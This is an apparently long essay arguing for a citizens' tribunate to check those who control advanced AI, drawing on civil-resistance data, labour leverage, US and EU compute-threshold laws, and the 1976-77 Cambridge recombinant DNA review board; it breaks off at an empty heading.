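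An elite that sees a strike coming can prepare for it. In February 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government dropped a plan to close British coal mines when the miners threatened to strike, partly because the power stations held too little coal. The government then built up the stocks, so the power stations kept running when the miners struck in March 1984. In the long run the country needed the miners as much as before, but they could not hold out long enough to use that leverage, and they went back a year later without an agreement.

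John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, wanted legal reform and popular pressure to support each other. *Liberal Plebeianism* (Arlen, 2022) describes how he urged reformers in Parliament to act as "tribunes of the poor". Mill also wanted workers to be strong enough to keep the middle classes in "salutary awe". By the model's logic, he was right to want both, because a reformer's vote in Parliament does little to make ignoring workers riskier.

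### Does mass non-cooperation work?

The best-known evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), for which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a regime or expel a foreign power. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) explains that each campaign needed at least 1,000 participants, and counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. India's independence movement was therefore only a partial success, because the British left more than a year after its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones.

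Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones had succeeded. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 percent in the 1990s but fell below 34 percent after 2010, when the rate for violent campaigns was even lower, at 8 percent.

Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements. In the 1990s the average campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, but after 2010 it drew only 1.3 percent. Organisers also relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. A Sunday march through the capital, however impressive, may barely disrupt production. By 2025 Chenoweth put more weight on the loyalty of police and soldiers, telling Harvard Magazine that they had become less likely to abandon the government.

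The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard, gives a much bleaker figure. It says that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The lab is probably counting something different, since a campaign can remove a ruler without winning democracy.

Activists often quote Chenoweth's finding that no government had survived a campaign that drew 3.5 percent of the population at its peak. That would be nearly 12 million people in the United States. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (April 2020), Chenoweth warned that the figure describes past campaigns and does not guarantee that future ones will succeed. Most successful movements never reached it. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed with more than 6 percent, and Harvard Magazine adds Brunei as a second exception.

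A movement of 3.5 percent of the population probably could not stop a country by itself. If its members produced 3.5 percent of the country's output, the elite in the example above would expect to lose less than 2 by refusing. Movements of this size seem to win by persuading better-placed people to stop cooperating. In Serbia in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on a crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions turned many white business owners against apartheid.

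Turnout may also be partly a result of success, because people join when a government already looks weak. According to the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin argues that Chenoweth and Stephan left failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent ones out of their data, and classed some campaigns as nonviolent even though people threw stones and burned cars. Chenoweth has since revised the data. If failed nonviolent campaigns are still missing, the true success rate is lower.

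These campaigns are also an imperfect guide to what would happen if a government defied a tribunate. A ruler gives up much less by accepting the veto of a single law than by yielding to a revolution, so the same amount of disruption should achieve more. But fewer people would risk their jobs to defend the veto of a tax law than to bring down a dictator.

The two exceptions, Bahrain and Brunei, were both monarchies that got most of their income from oil. In Bahrain, most workers came from abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help the government. In Brunei, British troops put down the 1962 revolt. Neither ruler depended on local people for money or force as much as Rome's nobles had. This is what we would expect from the model, although two cases cannot prove a rule.

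### Rulers who need fewer people

Advanced AI could put many more governments and companies in Bahrain's position. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, that need could disappear without anyone planning it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a deliberate version, in which a few leaders seize power using AI systems loyal to them. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse.

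Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, developed the economic argument in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. Everyone has labour to sell, and nobody can take it away from them, though it can lose its value. A billionaire who wants to hire a million people today has to find, persuade and organise them. With enough computing power, the same person could copy an AI worker a million times. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could neglect everyone else, as some oil states do.

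Surveillance can lower the other part of the calculation, the chance that a withdrawal succeeds. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informants. AI can search messages, camera footage and payments with far fewer people, so a government could find a strike's organisers before the strike began. If automation halved the share of output that people could stop, from 60 to 30 percent, and surveillance cut the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, the elite's expected loss would fall from 30 to 9 percent of output.

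Machines might also replace police who are reluctant to use force against a crowd that includes their relatives. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that force is always on the side of the governed, because even a tyrant has to persuade his guards to obey him. Autonomous weapons would still need people to build, supply and repair them, but a ruler might have to keep only a few thousand technicians loyal instead of an army.

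One reply is that automation will be partial for a long time, and s measures how much output people can stop, which can be far more than they produce. If AI does 95 percent of the work in a factory but nothing can leave until a human inspects it, the inspectors can stop everything. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the American East and Gulf coasts. They went back to work after three days, when employers offered to raise wages by about 62 percent over six years, and their final contract also limited automation. Partial automation can therefore increase the remaining workers' leverage, although it also gives employers a strong reason to replace them.

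Others reply that companies need customers, who need wages. This is true of companies as a whole, but each one gains by cutting its own wage bill and relying on the others to pay its customers' wages. Companies can also sell to one another, to governments and to the rich. If the state gave people money to spend, they would still be customers, but whoever controlled the payments would have power over them.

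The last reply is that states need consent. Hadshar does not expect the United States to abolish elections, but she thinks they could come to decide very little. In the future she describes, candidates compete over who will hand out the most, while a small group of oligarchs chooses the candidates and settles foreign policy and investment. She thinks people might not resist such extreme concentration of power, even though almost all of them would lose from it, because it could happen too fast, they might not notice in time, and rising wealth could buy off many of those able to object. She would expect only moderate concentration if AI stopped improving.

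The model helps explain why people might keep their incomes and still lose control. Suppose AI raises output from 100 to 1,000, while people can still stop only the same 60 units. With a p of 0.5, refusing them still costs the elite 30, so a payment of 20 is still worth making, and the elite can now easily afford it. But control over the economy is now worth far more. If sharing it would cost the elite 200, the elite will pay people and keep control. People can lose this kind of influence without becoming useless, if the economy they want to control grows faster than their ability to disrupt it.

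If people's leverage is going to decline, they should bargain for institutions early, while elites would still lose a lot by refusing. A tribunate won this way might last for a while on habit, courts and the loyalty of officials. But the elite would have to decide whether to obey each time the tribunate used its veto, and an elite that conceded when people could stop 60 percent of output might reconsider when they could stop only 10 percent.

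### Who can still stop the machines?

Staff at AI companies have already used their leverage once to reverse a board's decision. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board exercised its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days he was back and most of the directors had gone. Like the plebeians on the Sacred Mount, the employees were hard to replace and had somewhere else to go.

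The staff also had a financial interest in the outcome, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. The board they defeated was itself meant to be a check, since it controlled OpenAI on behalf of a charity whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity. The revolt is good evidence that leverage can beat legal authority, but it gives no reason to expect that staff will use that leverage for the public.

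Staff have sometimes acted on principle. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Managers risk little by ignoring a staff letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, unless its signatories are also ready to stop work. Their leverage may not last. If AI systems learn to do AI research, engineers will become replaceable sooner than the electricians who keep the data centres running.

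The chip supply is another weak point, but governments that can block exports of chips or the machines used to make them have more power over it than most of the people who make either. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Chip factories are already highly automated. When more than 6,000 workers at the South Korean chip maker Samsung Electronics went on strike in July 2024, the company reported no disruption to production, and the strikers returned within a month without a deal.

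Data centres also need land, water and electricity, so people with no technical skill can obstruct them. Data Center Watch, an American research project, counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, though only $18 billion of this was blocked outright. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer then planned to build it outside the city limits but, as a concession to residents, with a cooling system that would use much less water.

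A developer refused by one town can usually try another. If it considers ten towns and each has an independent 70 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is less than 3 percent. Towns would do much better if they agreed on common conditions, or if a state or national government set them. They should also act early, because once a data centre is running, the town may depend on its taxes.

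Customers are more numerous than any of these groups, but each one matters less. If five million people cancelled subscriptions that cost $20 a month, a company would lose $1.2 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of what Meta planned to spend on capital in 2026. Large businesses and government departments could do more damage by leaving, but executives and officials decide whether they leave.

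Much of the remaining leverage therefore belongs to skilled or well-placed minorities, who may not want what the majority wants. In May 1974 Protestant workers in Northern Ireland's power stations cut the electricity supply to bring down a government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power, and it collapsed within two weeks. A tribunate would have to win the support of such minorities and could not count on keeping it. Mill noticed this problem in France after the revolution of 1830. The moneyed interests sided with the people while excluded from power, but governed for themselves once they had it.

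## Who counts as the elite when power comes from control of AI?

Rome defined its elite by birth for some purposes and by office for others. Patricians could not become tribunes, but a tribune could veto any consul, including a plebeian one. Florence used one list of magnate families for almost every purpose, so a magnate's poor cousin could not become a prior and faced heavier penalties in court.

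A tribunate meant to check AI controllers, the people who can decide how the most capable AI systems are trained, secured, used or withheld, would need rules about who may not sit in it, whom it may investigate and whose decisions it may block. The harm from a mistake would depend on the rule. Someone wrongly barred from the lottery for seats loses a tiny chance of being picked, while someone needlessly investigated loses time and privacy. A veto could deprive customers of a useful product if it covers the wrong company, and it is useless if it leaves out the right one. Plebeian theorists have argued mostly about who may hold seats, where mistakes matter least, because a lottery would hardly ever pick one of a few thousand AI controllers.

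### Wealth, authority and fame

McCormick would exclude the wealthiest tenth of households, which in 2022 meant those with at least about $1.9 million in wealth, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances. A young engineer who earns $400,000 but is still repaying student loans is in the top tenth by income but far below it by wealth. In a later essay, McCormick (2017) described the people he would exclude as "the most wealthy and prominent citizens". Adding prominence would cover a powerful executive with little money, but nobody can measure prominence, and Florence's governments used a similar test of reputation against their rivals.

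Gordon Arlen counts people as oligarchs only if they have personal access to massive wealth and use it for political influence. Some evidence suggests that the very rich differ in their political views from the merely affluent. Arlen and Rossi cite a survey in which wealthy Americans were more hostile to regulation and welfare programmes than the general public. Those with at least $40 million held more extreme views than those with $5 million or less.

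The definition fits a billionaire who funds political campaigns, but not someone whose power comes from running a company. In 2023 Sam Altman told American senators that he owned no shares in OpenAI. He had become rich through other investments, but he would have had the same authority over OpenAI's models without that wealth. Arlen writes of "access" to wealth, so one could stretch the definition to include a company's money. It would then also cover many finance directors and pension-fund managers.

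Vergara would bar from her assemblies lobbyists for the wealthy and anyone in a "position of political, judicial, cultural or religious authority" (quoted in *Systemic corruption*, Guerrero's 2021 review of her book). She leaves out economic authority, so the assemblies would turn away an AI company's lobbyist but admit the executive who instructs the lobbyist. Running a system that answers millions of people's questions might count as cultural authority, but then editing a newspaper might too.

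Prinz and Westphal would exclude nobody from the lottery, because nobody yet knows all the forms power takes. That is a good reason to avoid a fixed list of elites when a new kind of power is emerging. But the people chosen by lottery would still have to decide whom to challenge, and without a rule they might choose whoever was unpopular that year.

### True by definition

Bagg finds a deeper problem in Vergara's criterion. If "elite" means people who hold political office, then every parliament is an elite body, and her claim that representative government favours an elite would be true by definition. The claim would apply equally to a parliament that taxed large fortunes heavily and to one that abolished inheritance tax, so it could not explain why they behaved differently.

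If "elite" means people with great wealth, Vergara's claim is empirical and might be false, because some parliaments might favour ordinary people and some local assemblies might favour the rich. Bagg thinks Vergara uses the narrow meaning when she decides who may attend the assemblies and the wider one when she explains why they are needed. Her later essay does describe oligarchy mainly by the share of wealth that the richest tenth own.

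Vergara partly answers this question in *Crisis of the Representative Republic*, the introduction to her book. She writes that the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices belong to the richest 2 percent and tend to share the outlook of people who benefit from the status quo. This factual claim gives her argument some content, but it describes only a tendency, and she names Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as an exception. Being that rich also rarely means holding one of these offices, since the richest 2 percent of American households number about 2.6 million.

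Defining the AI elite as "people who control AI" would have the same fault, because an elite would then control AI by definition. The case for a tribunate needs evidence that these people are few and that others have to live with their decisions. Stanger (2026) gives an example in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution*. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model to the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but she objects that a single private company made the decision, with no public deliberation and nobody to hold it accountable.

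Stanger also says that the same firm trains a model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and sets the rules for using it. Control may sometimes be more divided, since she herself reports that one laboratory has committed to buying $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider, which would give that provider some power over the laboratory.

### A test based on control

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks "who controls those who control the AI". In the extreme scenario he explores, governments absorb the leading AI companies into the security state as public-private partnerships. The companies could then withdraw their services from a firm they disliked, or from a whole country. A useful definition of the elite would therefore have to cover government officials as well as company executives.

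A definition of this elite would also have to cover some people with no formal authority, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission. Weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training. Stanger reports that new laptops can run a model with 120 billion weights, although the most capable models may need much larger machines.

On a control-based test, a person would count as an AI controller if they could do at least one of these things at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models:

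1. Use voting shares or a board seat to decide who runs the company.
2. Order, approve or stop a major training run or the release of a model.
3. Copy the weights, or use a model without the restrictions that apply to ordinary customers.
4. Cut off computing power or chips that the developer could not replace within six months.
5. As a public official, order the developer to change, hand over or withhold a model.

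Six imaginary people help to compare this test with the others. A well-known chief executive runs a frontier developer, owns almost no shares and has saved $3 million from her salary. A famous billionaire owns non-voting shares in the company and stays out of politics. A 27-year-old engineer with little savings can copy the weights. A career official of modest means can commandeer the model. The little-known head of a company that makes an essential chip is worth $30 million and makes no political donations. An accountant at the developer, whose household is worth $2 million, has no access to the models.

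The chief executive, engineer, official and chip supplier have power over advanced AI, but the investor and accountant do not. In the table, "escapes" means that a criterion misses someone who has this power, and "left out" means that it correctly excludes someone who doesn't.

| Criterion | Chief executive | Passive investor | Engineer | Official | Chip supplier | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
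| Richest tenth by wealth | Caught | Wrongly caught | Escapes | Escapes | Caught | Wrongly caught |
| Massive wealth used for influence | Escapes | Left out | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Left out |
| Political, judicial, cultural or religious authority | Escapes | Left out | Escapes | Caught | Escapes | Left out |
| Public reputation for power | Caught | Wrongly caught | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Left out |
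| No fixed criterion | Escapes | Left out | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Left out |
| Control over AI | Caught | Left out | Caught | Caught | Caught | Left out |

The control test gets every case right, but only because the table classifies people by their control over AI. Real events are harder. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the test would have listed the directors, who lost the dispute, and whoever at Microsoft could cut off OpenAI's computing power, although Microsoft had no seat on the board. But it would have missed most of the employees whose threat to leave decided the dispute, because none of them could have done much alone and a list of individuals cannot capture collective power.

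Who belongs on the list also depends on what the list is for. The billionaire can't decide anything at the company, but he could make or lose a fortune if a tribunate blocked a model's release. He should step aside from that case, as a judge with shares in the company would. The accountant should step aside too if she owns shares or could lose her job. The risk with the engineer is that she could steal the weights. A veto could not stop a theft, but investigators could find out how many people had the same access and whether anyone was watching them.

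This suggests three rules instead of one list. Anyone with a job at a frontier developer, or a large financial interest in one, would be ineligible for a seat, or would at least step aside from decisions about that company. The power to investigate could cover everyone who meets the control test, since answering questions is a fairly small burden. The veto would apply to particular decisions, such as releasing a model, whoever made them, so a founder couldn't avoid it by having a friend sign the order.

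### How the law picks out developers

A veto over such decisions needs a rule about which companies it covers. Several laws have such a rule, usually based on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

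California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use a figure ten times higher, 10^26 operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the same figure appeared in Executive Order 14110. President Biden signed that order in 2023 and President Trump revoked it in 2025, but the states kept the number. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26, so finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 such chips.

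The states save their heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the revenue of affiliated companies counts towards the total, so a developer can't avoid those duties by dividing $600 million of sales among three subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the laws, as written, apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so moving abroad would not help much either.

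New York first used a different test. The original act covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. At $2 an hour for each chip, a single training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million. A 2026 amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue, which narrowed the group with the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

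Revenue is easy to check but is a poor guide to power over AI, so a tribunate worried about who controls AI would do better to measure spending on computing. Investors reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence, a company started by one of OpenAI's founders, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product to sell. Such a company could train a very capable model and keep it for its own use. With no sales, it would never count as large under a revenue test, but New York's spending test would have covered it.

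### Finding the people behind a company

These thresholds identify companies, but a tribunate would also need the names of the people in charge to question them. New York partly meets this need by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list every person or entity that beneficially owns 5 percent or more of the developer. A beneficial owner is whoever benefits from or controls a share, even if it is in someone else's name. The developer must also list some former owners, which makes it harder to hide a stake by transferring it just before the filing. The act's text, from the New York State Senate, requires a new statement every two years, or sooner if there is a material change.

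Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, are public companies. Federal securities law already requires anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of their voting shares to report it.

A rule based on ownership can still miss the person in control. Suppose a founder owns 4 percent of a private company, but her shares carry 30 votes each and all others carry one. She has about 56 percent of the votes, enough to choose the board. If New York's "interest" means a share of the company's equity, she falls below the reporting threshold, while a passive investor with 6 percent of the equity and about 3 percent of the votes exceeds it.

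General laws on beneficial ownership have for years required companies to disclose who controls them. The federal Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in January 2024, required companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25 percent of them and who exercised "substantial control", which included senior officers. But the act exempted large operating companies, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Fox Rothschild's *NY Is First State to Mandate LLC Ownership Disclosures* describes a New York law modelled on the federal act, under which limited liability companies had to give their owners' names, dates of birth and business addresses. Britain's public register similarly covers anyone with the right to appoint or remove most of a company's directors.

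New York could combine its lower ownership threshold with Britain's test of control, which would require listing the founder with 4 percent. The chief executive who owns no shares would be listed only if the rule also covered senior officers, as the federal act did.

### Staying off the list

Owners can hide behind nominees, people who hold shares in their own names but follow someone else's instructions. Six nominees with 4.9 percent each would together hold 29.4 percent of a company, though each would be below New York's 5 percent line. The law would still require the real owner to appear, but officials would have to discover the arrangement. Bank records might show who paid for the shares, but officials might find no evidence if the nominees were loyal relatives who had paid for their own.

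In his article on the tribunes, McCormick warned that rich people can fund, groom or bribe political candidates who are not rich themselves. An AI company's owner could likewise appoint a chief executive of modest means who did whatever the owner wanted. The control test would cover both the owner and the chief executive, but investigators would have to look at who gave the instructions as well as who signed the documents.

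Developers might also stay below 10^26 operations by dividing the work. One company could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sell it to another, which could then train it with the same amount again. The states prevent this by counting later training toward the model's total. But as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports, opponents complained that the definition could then cover smaller firms that adapt other companies' models. The European Commission's guidelines offer a compromise, under which a firm that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of the model's developer only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training.

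More efficient training is the hardest method of evasion to prevent, and a company can do it without meaning to evade anything. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, below even the European threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation). New York's original act covered some smaller models with abilities similar to a frontier model's if the computing cost more than $5 million. The current definition depends on the 10^26 figure, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

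A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be far less capable than the best models of their time. If nobody changes the threshold, it will eventually cover many ordinary products while missing models trained with less compute that are as powerful as those that worry legislators now.

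### Who would keep the list?

Legislatures are too slow to adjust the threshold every year. California has asked its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions annually. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general. An agency could check developers' statements against the records of chip makers and cloud companies, where a customer who needs 29,000 chips for 100 days would be easy to spot.

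Under a federal executive order of June 2026, Stanger reports, the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models", and developers who join the voluntary scheme give the government up to 30 days of early access to them. The agency relies on tests of the models, so a capable model could make the list even if it was cheap to train. But the testing process is classified, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agency has left out a company the president favours.

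A better list would be based on public tests of what models can do, and would use computing and spending to identify which models need testing. An independent office could publish the list each year and give reasons for every entry. Companies could appeal to a court, and entries would lapse unless the office renewed them. The tribunate could ask the office to add a company but should not decide, because a majority of tribunes could otherwise subject any company they disliked to their veto.

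Officials who can direct a developer would be harder to list. Their orders may be secret, and staff in a government office would find it awkward to name their own superiors. The tribunate would be better suited to listing them, since its members would not owe their seats to anyone in government. But the tribunes would need permission to read classified orders, and today the officials who issue those orders largely decide who gets it.

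## Can lay citizens oversee technical experts?

Citizens who oversee technical decisions can face three separate problems. They face a knowledge gap when they do not understand the subject, an access gap when the people they oversee hold facts they cannot see, and a trust gap when they cannot tell which expert to rely on. For example, tribunes allowed to read a secret order might still not understand it, not know that a second order exists, or not know which engineer to believe if two explained it in opposite ways.

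Training narrows only the knowledge gap. If a developer ran 100 safety tests on a model and showed a panel only the 97 that went well, computer science professors on the panel would be misled as easily as bus drivers. Even legal control of a company does not guarantee access to information. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, said in 2024 that its board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Training cannot close the trust gap either, because experts disagree and a few weeks of classes would not let a tribune settle their disputes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but Hinton thinks AI could wipe out humanity and LeCun does not.

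### The Cambridge board

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced all three gaps in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. This research joins DNA from different organisms, usually inside bacteria, and some biologists feared that altered bacteria could escape and cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained organisms, and Harvard wanted to build a P3.

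Residents nearly missed Harvard's plan for a recombinant DNA laboratory. The university placed a notice among a local paper's classified advertisements that mentioned renovating space for research on cells, tumors and viruses, but not recombinant DNA (Scheffler, *Asilomar Goes Underground*, 2025). Harvard scientists who opposed the laboratory then invited a city councillor to a university meeting, and in June a weekly newspaper put the story on its cover. At the hearings that followed, recorded in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and for a board to review them.

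The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members himself. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected a board of supporters and opponents, since each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because he doubted he could find any without a fixed view. He appointed nine residents:

- the city's health commissioner, as chair
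- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a nurse who was also a social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- a structural engineer
- Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on environmental policy at Tufts University
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood committee

The chair gave up his vote to avoid a conflict of interest, which left eight voting members. None of the eight did biological research, but the body was hardly plebeian. Its nine members included two doctors and two former politicians, a mix that a lottery would rarely produce.

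Sullivan first gave the nine residents two months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*, but they met twice a week for about four. The Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* counts 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and another 25 hours of deliberation. McCormick's tribunes, working full time for about 1,750 hours a year, could spend the same 100 hours on each of about 17 questions.

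The board worked like a court, cross-examining experts from both sides. Scheffler reports that it wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". The board cannot have applied that standard literally, since nobody could have met it and the board approved the research. But the standard gave members a reason to ask what each assurance was based on. Krimsky wrote afterwards that many claims of safety rested on analogy, evolutionary theory and very little data. Laypeople can notice that an experiment hasn't been done even if they could never do it themselves. In *Dealing With Experts*, which appeared alongside Krimsky's comments, Park and Thacher (1977) argue that laypeople can judge experts the way political leaders do, by their records and what they stand to gain.

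Park and Thacher praised the board in the magazine of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had campaigned against Harvard's plan, so their praise is not neutral. Dalton provides better evidence in *DNA, Eventually*, where he reported that the board impressed both George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it.

The board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH's rules and some stricter ones. The most important extra rule required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that was unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, who by then chaired the board, said it had taken its additions from other groups' reports, and this one came from a University of Michigan study. The members read what different experts had proposed and chose the more cautious options,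 so they did not have to invent safety rules.

On 7 February 1977 the council defeated Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments too dangerous for a P3 laboratory with weakened bacteria. Institutions had to train their staff, check whether the bacteria were living in laboratory workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. A permanent Biohazards Committee could review every proposal and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. The ordinance applied to everyone, including companies, whereas the NIH's rules bound only the research it funded.

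The rules lasted. The council revived the review board in 1980 to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*), and the Biohazards Committee still exists under another name. By 2024 the Boston area had ninety local regulations of this kind. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe 2008) argues that Cambridge's strict ordinance helped anchor the biotechnology industry there. Scheffler agrees that companies came to value settled rules, because a public controversy could interrupt their plans at any time. Harvard and MIT would have attracted such companies anyway, but the ordinance clearly did not drive the companies out.

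All this is good evidence that laypeople can follow a technical dispute and reach a decision that both sides respect. It is weaker evidence that they judge risks accurately, because the research turned out to be much safer than its critics feared, and a board that simply trusted Harvard would also have looked wise. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored bioterrorism.

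### From bacteria to AI

The Cambridge board depended on dissenting experts. Wald and his colleague Ruth Hubbard could oppose Harvard in public and keep their jobs. AI companies bind their staff to confidentiality, and until 2024 OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. Many academics criticise AI, but few have seen inside a frontier developer. Biologists also published their methods, whereas AI developers treat model weights, training data and many test results as trade secrets.

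Time and geography also helped Cambridge. P3 research stopped for seven months while the city decided, and in that time an AI developer might release a new model and start training the next. A city can inspect a laboratory, but it cannot keep out a model that a company trains in another state. Even in 1977, Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Councillor Barbara Ackermann warned that scientists might do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

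The moratorium is the feature most worth copying. Sullivan's letter let the board request reports from the universities but not demand them, and the board needed his approval to hire consultants. The universities still had a strong reason to cooperate, because the research could not resume until the city was satisfied. A tribunate that could delay a model's release while waiting for answers would have similar leverage.

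### What lay panels on AI have done

Governments and companies have often asked laypeople about AI, but mostly about how it should behave and seldom about whether a company should build or release it. Some used citizens' juries or assemblies, in which a small group hears evidence for several days. A deliberative poll surveys a much larger sample, lets people discuss the subject in small groups with experts on hand, and then surveys them again.

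| Exercise | Participants | Task | Result | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British citizens' juries, 2019 | 36 people in two juries, five days each | Weigh accuracy against explanations in automated decisions | Accuracy mattered more in medicine; explanations mattered more in hiring and criminal justice | Informed the data regulator's guidance |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people, three weekends | Advise on the European Union's approach to AI | Recommendations to ministers | Advisory |
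| Meta's community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries, in a deliberative poll | Say how chatbots should behave | Most accepted humanlike chatbots that remember past conversations, if users know | Meta decided what to use |
| OpenAI's democratic inputs, 2023 | Ten teams with $100,000 each; one team consulted 500 Americans | Design ways for the public to set rules for AI | Prototypes | OpenAI set up a team to build on them |
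| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | Propose and vote on principles for a chatbot | A test model that showed less social bias and was about as capable | Anthropic later gave its Claude models one principle from the exercise |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Rank chatbot answers by personal preference | OpenAI compared the rankings with its own rules and found broad agreement, with some disputes | OpenAI changed some rules and left others alone |

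None of these exercises had binding power. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran Meta's poll, also arranged an advisory forum on AI agents in 2025 for several companies, including Meta and Microsoft. The Belgian panel began work after European negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act, so it could do little to change them.

In its 2023 call for proposals, OpenAI said its experiments were not "intended to be binding for decisions", at least for now. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell objects that such exercises ask the public about issues that companies find awkward, such as how a chatbot should discuss politicians, but not about those that affect profits, such as who decides when to release a model. Companies can also ignore conclusions they dislike. He does not think the exercises are merely for show, since he has met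 many people in the field who sincerely believe in them.

The exercises had some value. Only about half of the principles that Anthropic's participants produced overlapped with the company's own, and the one Anthropic later adopted, on respect for people with disabilities, may have improved its models. But Anthropic chose which principle to adopt. Although the Cambridge board was also advisory, it had far more influence because an elected council had stopped the research and was waiting for the board's answer.

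### Who chooses the experts?

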